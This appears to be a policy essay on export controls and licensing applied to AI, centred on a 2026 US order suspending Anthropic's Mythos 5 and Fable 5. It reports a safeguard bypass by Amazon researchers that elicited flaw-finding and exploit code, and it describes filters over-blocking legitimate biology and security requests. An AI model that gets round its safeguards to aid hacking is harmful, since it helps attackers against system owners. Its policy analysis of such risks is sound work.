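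The threshold is a combined "total processing performance" of 12 million, or roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Linked data centres count together, so a provider cannot avoid the limit by spreading the customer's work across several buildings. The rule also covers later changes of use, so a data centre that bought its chips for local customers needs a licence before it rents more of them to a Chinese customer than the limit allows, even if it was not a party to the original export.

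The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products to online shoppers. Otherwise, it mostly applies regardless of what customers do with the chips. Officials regulate who owns the hardware and the amount of computing, which are both easier to check than a program's purpose. The rule also removed the control list's entry for AI model weights, which the government had never enforced.

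### Eight years of arguing about intrusion software

In December 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 41 countries that coordinate their export controls, added the systems behind spyware to its control list. European companies had been selling these systems to governments that used them against journalists and dissidents. The group defined "intrusion software" as software that evades detection or defeats a computer's protections in order to take or alter data, or to make a program follow outside instructions. It listed the systems and software for creating, operating, delivering or communicating with intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but not intrusion software itself.

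The controls left out intrusion software itself to protect security researchers. The entry on technology largely undid that protection, because a researcher who explains to a software company how to exploit a flaw in its product may be giving it the technology to develop intrusion software.

The US draft, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (May 2015), would have required a licence to export the items it covered to any country except Canada. Officials would by default have refused licences for products that supported "zero-day" exploits, which use flaws still unknown to the software's maker.

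BIS had asked how the draft would affect legitimate research, and it received more than 260 comments. Researchers complained that the definition covered their ordinary testing tools. A bug report often has to include a working exploit, because companies may not believe the flaw is real without one. Under the deemed-export rule, two colleagues of different nationalities might have needed a licence to discuss a flaw, even in the same office. Google warned that it might have to apply for thousands, perhaps tens of thousands, of licences. Attackers could exploit a flaw while an application was pending.

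The objections were not only hypothetical. Japan had already adopted the entry, and Hewlett-Packard withdrew from sponsoring a phone-hacking contest in Tokyo that autumn because of the legal complications. (Such contests pay researchers to reveal flaws so that manufacturers can fix them.)

In July 2015, while the comment period was still open, someone published the internal files of Hacking Team, an Italian spyware company. The files showed sales to governments with poor human rights records, including Sudan's. The entry was meant to control this trade, and Italy had already adopted it. Its definition of spyware worked well enough in this case, but licensing officials failed by giving the company a broad export licence, which the Italian government revoked only in 2016.

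American officials abandoned their draft and went back to the Wassenaar group. In December 2017 the group exempted technology that people exchange to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to cyber incidents. It also narrowed the wording on operating and communicating with intrusion software to "command and control", and exempted software whose only function is to install updates with the owner's permission.

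The United States adopted the revised entry in an interim rule published in October 2021 (Federal Register, 2021). An exception in the rule, Authorized Cybersecurity Exports, allows exports to most countries without a licence. The exception excludes many government buyers in countries of concern. It also does not apply if the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the product against a computer system without the owner's authorisation. The rule took effect on 7 March 2022 after a delay (Mohawk Global, *Interim Rule for New Cybersecurity Export Controls Delayed to March*, 2022).

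Lawyers had reservations. DLA Piper's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2021) called the exception "highly fact-specific", which limited its usefulness, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Releases Interim Final Rule on Export Controls for Cybersecurity Items* predicted considerable added complexity for the security community. The rule was still much better than the 2015 draft. The negotiators had tried to identify dangerous software by its technical features but found that defenders' software had the same ones, so they relied heavily on who the buyer was and whether the target's owner had agreed.

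Two weeks after the rule came out, BIS put the Israeli spyware maker NSO Group on the Entity List. Israeli officials had licensed NSO's exports for years, which shows that the strictness of export controls depends on the government issuing the licences.

### Waiting times, checks and smugglers

BIS processed nearly 38,000 licence applications in fiscal 2023, approving 85 percent in an average of 38 days, according to Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* (2026). For 2025, the bureau reports about 30,500 applications and an average of 62 days, which it calls expeditious because the legal benchmark is 90 days and the 2024 average was 60. A July 2026 letter to BIS on the Senate Banking Committee's website (2026) compares the 62 days with 2023 and says the agency's work seems to have "ground to a halt". Both sets of figures can be right, but most of the increase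 in the average came before 2025.

The average excludes applications still pending at BIS, which may help explain why exporters report much longer waits. CSIS, a Washington research institute, surveyed 31 technology firms between January and March 2026, and 56 percent of those answering reported average reviews of more than 180 days. Firms that sold mainly to China reported a median of 210 days, compared with 135 for the rest. Just over half had lost business because of delays, and several complained of especially long waits for deemed exports.

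CSIS recruited these firms through trade associations that want faster licensing, and firms with grievances were probably more likely to respond. The comparison with other exporters rests on seven firms. The US-China Business Council's *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (2026) reports a survey of companies trading with China that supports the same conclusion but has a similar bias. Only 30 percent of respondents believed that BIS largely followed its own procedures and timelines. Staffing may be part of the problem. BIS had not drawn up a long-term workforce plan since 2016, according to a congressional audit covered in Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs Better Communication About Export Licenses With Other Agencies, GAO Says* (2025).

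Enforcement figures can also be misleading. BIS collected about $324 million in penalties in 2025, up from $16 million in 2024. One settlement, with the design software company Cadence, accounted for $95 million of the $108 million in civil penalties. In fiscal 2025, officials made 1,840 checks in 73 countries on what buyers were doing with American goods, or about six checks for every hundred licence applications. All but 54 of the checks took place after shipment.

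In March 2026, federal prosecutors charged three people, including a co-founder of Super Micro, with conspiring to send $2.5 billion worth of the company's servers to China through front companies in Southeast Asia. If the charges are true, a great deal of equipment got past the controls before anyone stopped it. Nobody has a reliable figure for total smuggling. The State Department's separate checks on military exports found problems in just under a third of the cases it closed in fiscal 2025, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Defense Export Checks Find Compliance Improvements*. But officials choose suspicious transactions to check, so the rate among ordinary ones is presumably lower.

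The benefits of the controls are even harder to establish. The BIS report asserts that they had a "positive impact" on national security, but supports this mainly with counts of penalties, seizures and new rules, which measure the agency's activity. Measuring the benefit would require estimating what foreign armies would have bought without the controls and how soon they found substitutes. In the CSIS survey, 88 percent of respondents had foreign competitors with comparable products, which suggests that for many goods the controls delay buyers only briefly.

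### What would carry over to AI tasks

Lawmakers could apply the same layers to AI fairly directly. A short list could name the most dangerous tasks, and a catch-all could cover unlisted work when the AI company knows it has a forbidden purpose. Lawmakers could also borrow from the nuclear rules by giving known customers general permission for ordinary work, subject to reporting, and requiring individual approval for a few tasks no matter who asks.

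The knowledge test may be the most useful part. It is a workable middle ground between punishing AI developers only for knowing help and punishing them for any negligent help, because a red flag creates a duty to ask questions. A small design agency that asks an AI to map a hospital's network is like the bakery ordering lasers. The provider could ask for the hospital's written consent and refuse if the customer had no good answer.

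Export officials can attribute an employee's knowledge to the firm, but at an AI company an automated filter may flag a conversation that no employee reads. A legislature would have to decide whether the firm then "knows" what the filter detected. If so, the firm would have a reason to install a worse filter, so the law would also need a version of the rule against self-blinding. Such a rule would be hard to reconcile with contracts in which AI companies promise not to keep customers' prompts.

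Checks on end users would only partly carry over to AI. A provider can confirm that a customer exists and controls the system it wants to test, but it can do little afterwards. An inspector can visit a surveying firm to see whether it still has its gravity meter, whereas someone who receives instructions from an AI can copy them in a second.

Export law also depends on something crossing a border, so it does little when the thief, the AI company and the victim are all in Ohio. Deemed-export rules extend the law to conversations with foreign nationals inside the country, but only by treating nationality as a sign of danger. If such rules covered requests for security flaws, they would obstruct a foreign engineer defending an American hospital and would not restrict an American attacking it.

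BIS handles far fewer license applications in a year than ChatGPT receives health questions in a day, and takes about two months to process the average one. Officials could individually review AI requests for only a tiny class of tasks, and automated systems would have to handle the rest.

Export controls rely on companies that can afford to comply. Of the firms CSIS surveyed, 94 percent had full-time compliance staff. The few developers of the most capable hosted models could hire compliance staff too, and probably should. But the publisher of an open-weight model has no customers to question, and American export rules generally don't restrict published software.

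## What happened when export controls were applied to an AI model?

In June 2026 the American government used export law to restrict access to an AI model for the first time. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent an "is informed" letter to Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, requiring a licence before any foreign person could use the company's two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Within hours, both models were unavailable to all users worldwide.

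### Nineteen days

Anthropic had released Fable 5 on 9 June as a public version of Mythos, whose hacking abilities it had considered too dangerous for wide release. Fable came with safeguards meant to stop people from using those abilities. Officials had tested it before the release and approved it, according to a person close to the company quoted in Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

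Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one, Tom's Hardware reported. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives two conflicting accounts of how serious this was. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the bypass made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the bypass as little more than asking the model to read code and fix its flaws. Anthropic said the flaws Fable found were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without any bypass.

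The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon and threatened criminal and civil penalties. It covered foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic employees. Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get the models.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal bases for the controls. The first is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the Commerce Department had never used this power before. The second is a regulation that lets the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to foreign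 military intelligence.

Americans could lawfully have kept using both models. But Anthropic switched them off for everyone because, as its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains, it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

On 14 June, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the administration to lift the restrictions. Lutnick sent a second letter on 26 June, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*. The letter allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 without a licence to organisations named in an annex, to their foreign employees and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Fable 5 remained under export controls, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

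The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and access returned the next day. DW reported that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks proactively and to cooperate with the government. Lutnick publicly explained the decision by saying that officials had worked with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026), which gives the next developer to face such controls very little guidance.

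### Questions from Congress

While the models were still off, two Democratic and two Republican members of the House sent Lutnick twelve questions, which Rep. Liccardo's office published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked what the factual basis was for the military intelligence finding, whether unrestricted models had the same abilities, and who would decide when access could resume. They also asked whether the department had followed the consultation and public notice process that the 2018 Act requires before officials identify an emerging technology.

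Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, testified at a House hearing in July that there had been no interagency review and that the law required none, according to S&P Global (2026). He said the departments that review licence applications do not have to approve "is informed" letters. This accounts for the missing licensing review, but it does not show that BIS could skip the separate process for emerging technologies. The June letter also relied on the part of the Act that covers those technologies.

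After a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House, Kessler denied that the decision rested on a phone call. He said the government had evaluated the risks itself, and named the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a different part of the Commerce Department, as the body that assesses models.

Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the government was increasingly making major policy through private letters to single companies instead of rules for everyone. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the agency's policies before paying for more enforcement. Some observers suspected retaliation, since Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models. An essay in War on the Rocks makes a criticism that applies whatever the motives were. It argues that even if the technical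 evidence was sound, officials had no standard process for testing it and no remedy proportionate to it.

### Is an answer an export?

Suppose a programmer in Toronto asks Fable to explain an error message, and Fable replies. Whether Anthropic has exported anything depends on what the law controls. Rozenshtein considers whether it controls the model's weights (its trained parameters), particular answers, or any use of the model.

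| What the law would control | When the company would need a licence | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Before sending a copy abroad or giving foreign staff access to one | Users of a hosted model never receive the weights |
| Particular answers | Before giving a foreign user an answer that contains controlled technology | Somebody has to classify the answers |
| All use of the model | Before serving any foreign user | Remote use may not be an export |

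The June letter covered all use of Fable, which Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls a considerable stretch. A deemed export requires a release of technology or source code, and a release has to reveal something about the technology. BIS explained in a 2016 rule that potential access alone is not a release. Fable's users send text and get text back, while the weights, architecture and source code stay on the servers.

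BIS had also taken this view of ordinary software that customers use over the internet, in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014. Mayer Brown found those opinions still posted on the bureau's website. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export law to remote access. The bill suggests that legislators thought BIS lacked this power, although they sometimes pass laws to confirm a power an agency already has.

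The government could reply that a model's answers can be used to copy it. In distillation, a rival sends a model an enormous number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese laboratories, including DeepSeek, of doing this. On this argument, a company whose model answers enough of a rival's questions has handed over much of its technology, even if no file leaves its servers.

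The Harvard essay compares this with ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and computers run object code, which people mostly can't. An engineer can reconstruct source code from object code with a lot of effort, but the deemed-export rule excludes object code. The comparison is imperfect because that exclusion applies only inside the United States. Still, distillation takes far more questions than the Toronto programmer will ever ask, so it would justify limits on suspicious accounts more easily than a ban on every foreigner.

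Rozenshtein raises the possibility that individual answers are controlled technology. The regulations define "technology" to include information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. If Fable told someone abroad how to operate a controlled hacking tool, that person would certainly have received the information, so nobody would need to argue about whether access to the model was itself a release.

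Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that existing export control law already applies to AI outputs, because coverage depends on what the information is for, not on whether a person or a machine wrote it. The article describes the Law Reform Institute's tests of public models from four American developers. Each model produced information that would probably count as controlled military data in at least one category, though the testers used no tricks. The testers did not build anything to check whether the answers were accurate.

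The article treats the developer as the exporter, at least when the developer also runs the model, because the developer decides who gets access. A user's trickery would not automatically protect the developer from civil penalties. The exemption for published information would not always apply, because a model trained on public text can combine scattered facts into guidance that nobody has published, and an answer to one person is not a publication.

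This seems the soundest of the legal theories, but it would be very hard to apply. An expert may need hours to decide whether a document contains controlled technology. Whether a licence is needed also depends on the recipient's nationality and location, and users can lie about both. A Canadian in Canada might need no licence for information that a Russian in Russia could not have at all.

Even if the theory is correct, it does not justify the June letter. The letter named two models, but did not specify any kinds of answer or any controlled items that the answers might help someone make. A rule about dangerous answers would not have affected the Toronto programmer.

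Even if access counts as an export, the order was broader than its stated reason. The regulation on military intelligence applies to listed countries, including China and Russia, but the letter covered citizens of every foreign country. Mayer Brown accepts that the worry about foreign military intelligence had a factual basis, but knows of no precedent for a worldwide licence requirement on these grounds.

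The Treasury's sanctions on Russia already restrict some cloud services, but they have drawbacks as an alternative to export controls. They rest on a different statute, which exempts "informational materials", and the Treasury has no direct equivalent of the "is informed" letter.

### One rule for every request

Whether the order applied depended on who was asking and which model they used, regardless of what they asked. It covered a French student who wanted a poem translated but not an American planning a break-in. The American lost access only because Anthropic could not tell him apart from the student.

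The remedy that ended the dispute restricted tasks, and it was much narrower than the order. Anthropic trained a new classifier, an automatic filter for a particular kind of request, which blocked the Amazon researchers' technique more than 99 percent of the time. CAISI reviewed the safeguards before the government lifted the controls. But RANE (2026) noted that Fable would now pass some routine work, including coding and debugging, to an older model, Opus 4.8. If the bypass really amounted to asking the model to find and fix flaws, this was hard to avoid, because honest programmers ask for the same thing.

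The order also did not restrict other companies' models. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which GPT-5.5 completed a simulated cyberattack in two of ten attempts and a preview version of Mythos completed it in three. Ten attempts are too few to rank the two models, but the results show that Anthropic was not the only company whose model could do this.

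Open-weight models were further behind. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes British and American government tests of Kimi K3, a Chinese model released in July. On a simulated corporate network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models did so six or seven times. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so an ordinary customer would have got less help from them. These figures suggest that the June order could have denied foreign attackers a useful tool, though probably not for long.

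The export controls also denied foreign defenders access to the model. Woodward and Rogoyski, of the University of Surrey, complain that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning and had no remedy under their contracts. They want allied governments to negotiate guarantees of access, pool computing power regionally and keep open-weight models as a fallback. They do not expect most countries to train their own leading models, because it costs too much.

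Foreign developers used the order to advertise their own models. Lawfare reports that within days, the Chinese company Z.ai released an open-weight model and promised borderless access, and Japan's Sakana offered "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Work on both models must have begun before the order, so it more likely influenced how the companies advertised them than why they built them.

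### The earlier control on weights

The Biden administration had tried a narrower control in January 2025, when its AI Diffusion Rule added the weights of certain advanced models to the control list and limited how many chips each country could buy. Someone who has a model's weights and enough computing power can run the model without the developer's safeguards, or retrain it. Weights are also fairly easy to regulate, because a company can secure the file that contains them and someone has to copy that file to transfer them. The rule did not restrict people who only used a hosted model.

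In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, which had been published and covered the whole industry. The Commerce Department said the rule "would have stifled American innovation" (quoted in Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, 2026). The entry for weights stayed on the list, unenforced, until November 2026. In June 2026, the administration sent one company a private letter imposing a much broader restriction than the rule had.

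The problem that officials described in June was what foreigners might get a hosted model to do, and controlling the weights would not have solved it. Rozenshtein points out that such a control would mainly have affected Anthropic's foreign employees, perhaps including researchers the company needed to repair the safeguards.

### The lawsuit and the unpublished framework

On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, an American customer, asked a federal court in Washington to vacate the order, The Next Web (2026) reported. The company had built its platform on Fable 5 and had employees in Canada. It claimed that the government had exceeded its powers under both the 2018 Act and the emergency powers law behind many sanctions, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026).

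A week later the government lifted the controls, so Legion regained access. American courts often dismiss a case once the dispute has ended, and a dismissal here would leave open whether access is an export. Legion could answer that the government should not avoid a ruling by withdrawing an order it remains free to repeat. Lutnick expressly reserved the right to adjust the licence requirements in his letter of 26 June, which would support that argument.

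The November 2026 rule on rented chips does not settle the question either, because the licence applies to the hardware, not to each customer's use of it.

For new models, the administration has pointed developers to the voluntary framework in an executive order of 2 June. Under it, a developer can show the government a model up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" for early access. Kessler told the July hearing that companies now knew BIS had tools to limit a model's distribution if they did not use the framework. After Anthropic's experience, companies may feel they have little choice but to take part.

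Companies also had trouble finding out what the framework required. IAPP reported that, before the November elections, the White House had outlined it to a handful of firms but had not published the details. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued to obtain the framework.

### The process Anthropic asked for

Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models. In June it objected to the procedure and called for a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Days before the order, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed that the government be able to block a model if outside assessments showed unacceptable risks, with protections against political favouritism. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic also wanted state AI laws to survive unless Congress passed a law at least as rigorous as the company's own proposal.

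The company later circulated a draft bill in Congress, and Politico published it on 16 October. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists its main terms. The Commerce Department could block a model only by persuading a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. No other agency could suspend a model. Independent evaluators would check the models and report any imminent risk within 72 hours.

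If Anthropic's account of the Amazon bypass is right, the government would have lost under this bill, because a few minor, known flaws fall far below its thresholds. If Sacks's account is right, officials would have had to prove that an attack on that scale was imminent, which is difficult before anyone has attacked. If they had succeeded, the court could have stopped harmless uses along with dangerous ones, because the bill, like the June letter, applies to whole models.

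Safety advocates thought the bill made blocking a model far too hard. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, notes that the court would owe no deference to the department or the evaluators. The court would have to consider how a blocking order would hurt the developer, users and the public, but Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode observed that the bill did not require it to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

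Under the bill, evaluators would need no licence and could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that they would compete to offer the cheapest and least troublesome audits. The bill would also override state laws on frontier AI, such as California's SB 53, but would never let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or define a safe model. Any stronger rule would need another act of Congress. Hashim preferred the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill from July, though he thought Anthropic's draft was better on company security and the risks of automated AI research.

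Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the draft bill put the company's existing proposals into legislative language and left out some of what it wanted. He conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) replied that Cimino had missed the central problem and that Anthropic seemed content with a compromise that was no longer acceptable.

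The June letter helps explain why Anthropic wanted a judge involved. But a bill could let officials suspend a model for a few days and then require them to justify the suspension in court, which would protect developers from arbitrary orders without making the government wait for a hearing. Unlicensed evaluators offer no such protection, so the critics have the stronger argument on that point.

Amodei has since asked the government again to apply his proposed rules to every frontier developer. Terry (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the proposals had met with a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

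## Would it help to license the people who ask?

In June 2026, Commerce Secretary Lutnick restored access to Mythos 5 for more than 100 organisations (The Business Times, *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations*, 2026), in effect licensing them to ask it questions. A licensing authority first checks facts about an applicant, then permits that applicant to do something other people may not. This is attractive for AI because the facts that distinguish a security tester from a thief are rarely in the request.

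### What a licence can cover

A licence can cover a person, a site, a project or a single transaction. A doctor's licence to practise covers a person, while an export licence typically covers particular transactions.

| Licence for | What the authority can check | What it still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| A person | Identity, training, criminal record | What the person will do next |
| A site | Locks, accounts, record-keeping, who is in charge | Whether a particular job there is sensible |
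| A project | Purpose, methods, safeguards, a client's consent | Whether the staff will keep to the plan |
| A transaction | The recipient, the item, the amount and the stated reason | How it fits with the applicant's other transactions |

If a clinic hires a tester to attack its appointment system, a personal licence would show that she is qualified, but a qualified tester can also attack a hospital that never hired her. A project licence would require her to show the clinic's consent. Most working systems therefore combine several kinds of licence.

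### Dangerous pathogens

An American laboratory needs federal permission to possess, use or transfer any of several dozen "select agents", such as Ebola virus, ricin and the bacterium that causes anthrax. The Federal Select Agent Program, which the health and agriculture departments run together, registers the laboratories.

The laboratory first submits a form that lists its rooms, the agents it wants, who will handle them and what work they will do. The FBI searches official records on each person. Grounds for disqualification include a conviction for a crime punishable by more than a year in prison, unlawful drug use, and being in the country illegally. Inspectors then visit the site. If the laboratory meets the rules, it gets a certificate for the agents and work it described, and must normally renew it every three years. It also needs permission for each transfer of an agent and for a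 few especially risky experiments.

At the end of 2024, the programme had 230 registered organisations and 8,902 approved individuals. During the year it granted 4,210 personal approvals, including renewals, and refused 18 people. Four of them appealed unsuccessfully. Officials carried out 196 inspections without suspending or revoking any registration.

New laboratories can wait a long time for registration. In 2024 officials considered 15 applications. They approved seven, including one from 2019, applicants withdrew two, and six were still pending at the end of the year. Some applicants may not have finished building or repairing their laboratories. Slow paperwork after inspections doesn't seem to be the main cause of delay, since the Federal Select Agent Program took an average of 19 business days to issue its final inspection reports in 2025. The scheme also started with a backlog, and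 in 2003 the government issued provisional registrations because the Attorney General needed more time for the security checks, according to a notice on vLex.

The low refusal rate is hard to interpret, because universities may screen people before they apply and people with criminal records may not apply at all. But a records check cannot find a dangerous person who has a clean record. Bruce Ivins, for example, researched anthrax for the Army, so he had a legitimate reason to work with it. The FBI concluded that he sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001, though he died before any trial.

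The rules probably made research more expensive. *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act on select agent research in the United States* (Beatrice Dias, Leonardo Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2010) counted papers on anthrax and Ebola and found that both fields grew after 2002, in papers and in researchers. But each million dollars of funding produced far fewer papers, which implied that the cost of research had risen two- to fivefold. The rules may not explain all of this increase, because the government spent heavily on biodefence after the 2001 anthrax letters and new laboratories take years to produce results. Authors also left the field faster than those in a comparison field that studied an unregulated bacterium. A 2010 executive order, reproduced by CustomsMobile, acknowledged concerns that the cost and complexity of compliance "could discourage research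 or other legitimate activities".

### Controlled drugs

The Controlled Substances Act of 1970 created a much larger system. People and businesses that make, distribute, prescribe or do research with controlled drugs must generally register with the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), and about two million have done so. A doctor first needs a licence from her state, and a business needs a separate registration for each main site where it handles the drugs. A scientist who wants to study a drug on the strictest schedule must also submit a research plan, so the drug system licenses some projects as well as people. Patients don't register, because a doctor has already decided they should have the drug.

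The DEA also limits the total supply by setting a yearly national production quota for each drug on the two strictest schedules and giving manufacturers individual shares. Registrants must count their stock at least every two years and keep records of what they receive and send out. Wholesalers must look for orders of unusual size, pattern or frequency and report them to the DEA. An AI company could similarly cap how much restricted work an account may request and report customers who suddenly ask for much more.

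These controls failed badly during the opioid epidemic, although manufacturers, wholesalers, pharmacies and doctors all had registrations. In 2017 the wholesaler McKesson agreed to pay $150 million over its failure to report suspicious orders. The Justice Department said that McKesson had processed more than 1.6 million orders at its Colorado warehouse in about five years and reported 16 of them as suspicious. In 2019 the department's inspector general found that the DEA had raised the oxycodone production quota by more than 400 percent between 2002 and 2013, and that its central database of suspicious orders contained reports from only eight of about 1,400 manufacturers and distributors. McKesson was supposed to question customers whose orders earned it money, and an AI company that vets its own customers has the same conflict of interest.

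### Giving defenders a head start

Toby Shevlane (2022) set out the basis for the AI companies' present schemes in *Structured Access*. Under this approach, a developer keeps a model on its own servers and lets people use it remotely instead of publishing it. The developer has to restrict what users can do and stop them from removing the restrictions by modifying or reverse-engineering the model. Shevlane argued that cloud services suit this best, because a developer has much less control over software on a user's own computer.

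A developer could apply structured access identically to everyone, but *Asymmetry by Design* (Shaun Ee, Chris Covino and colleagues, 2025) proposed "differential access" for cybersecurity. Developers would promote wide access to low-risk abilities, manage access to riskier ones, and deny access to the most dangerous ones by default. Defenders would have priority at every level, so that they could repair their systems before attackers had equally good tools. OpenAI makes a similar case for biology in *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, saying that frontier AI should "meaningfully advantage" people who work to prevent and detect biological threats.

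The head start may be short. According to VPN Central's *Anthropic Expands Project Glasswing as Claude Mythos Preview Reaches 150 More Organizations*, Anthropic expected models with Mythos-level hacking abilities to become more common within six to twelve months. A hospital that takes a year to install security fixes would gain little from the head start.

### Trusted access for cybersecurity

Trusted access means giving vetted users model abilities that the public can't use. Anthropic began offering this in April 2026 to what its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) calls a small group of organisations. Since October it has offered the three tiers of access described in its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

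| Tier | Who may apply | Work it unlocks | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Analysing malware, responding to attacks, confirming flaws | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Writing exploits, authorised break-in tests | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Authorised tests of systems such as power grids | None |

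An individual has to describe the work and show a government photo ID, and may also have to take a live selfie. A company's own testing team has to provide much more for Red Team Access, including evidence of the company's security programme and the testers' skills. It must also confirm that somebody with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Anthropic and the US government together review every application for the top tier.

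Approval normally covers only work on the applicant's own systems and independent bug-hunting. A security firm needs separate approval for each service it offers to clients. Some work, including extortion and the mass destruction of data, is off limits in every tier.

Under these rules, the researcher with the second-hand infusion pump could get Defense Access, which should help her confirm the flaw. But she could not get Red Team Access to write the exploit, because Anthropic gives it only to organisations.

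PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* describes how OpenAI launched its programme in February 2026 with automated identity checks and later added tiers for people who offered more proof that they were defenders. SecurityBrief US reported that OpenAI then began expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Members of the highest tiers could use GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model with fewer restrictions on security work. OpenAI's terms allow only defensive and authorised work and forbid members from sharing their credentials. A separate tier serves governments, which may not use it for offensive operations.

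These membership figures don't show how many applicants the companies refused or whether any members misused their access. Users mostly describe obstacles. A security writer at AppSec Santa (2026) asked Claude Code to help analyse a worm that searched for Claude Code's own files. The tool refused and referred him to the verification programme. Filters can still wrongly block users after they are approved. A customer, Fintable (2026), posted an email in which Anthropic told approved users how to report such errors. Anthropic also acknowledges that high demand has pushed Red Team reviews past the two-week target.

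### Trusted access for biology

When Anthropic released Fable 5, a filter sent almost all biology questions to a weaker model. In August 2026, Anthropic narrowed the filter and cut these diversions by about 85 percent in its tests, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Most of the questions no longer diverted concerned everyday health and education. The filter continued to divert work in areas such as virology, toxicology and molecular design.

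Anthropic did this because a scientist's request can look much like an attacker's. Researchers who make live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against, and the inventors of the blood pressure drug captopril began with toxic parts of snake venom. The company's Life Sciences Verification Program now gives professionals access to Claude models, including Mythos, with looser biology safeguards.

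OpenAI offers several kinds of special access. Under *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, vetted organisations can use its main models for biology. They must prove their identity and affiliation, show that the research fits their institution's mission, and confirm that they have channels for reporting misconduct, controls against misuse by insiders, and a named person who oversees access. Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) reported that a more specialised model, GPT-Rosalind, went to selected enterprise customers in April 2026. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* gives select institutions a less restricted version of its services, but only if they already have a service agreement.

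### A small laboratory asks for help

Suppose a five-person university laboratory wants to develop a sheep vaccine against Rift Valley fever, a viral disease that also affects people. Its director asks an AI to compare genetic changes that might weaken the virus. The AI company's filter blocks the request because research into what weakens a virus can also reveal what makes it dangerous.

Under personal licensing, the authority would check the records of all five and probably find nothing. The check would be fairly quick, but it would reveal nothing about the vaccine. Scientific training doesn't prove a peaceful purpose either. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026) reports that Anthropic blocked scientists who had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development".

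For a site licence, inspectors would check that only the five can use the restricted accounts and that the university keeps proper logs. If the laboratory grows the virus, it should already be registered with the pathogen programme, but if it works only on computers, it has nothing to register and no inspector has ever visited. The programme's rules apply when somebody possesses a pathogen, and the AI may answer long before that.

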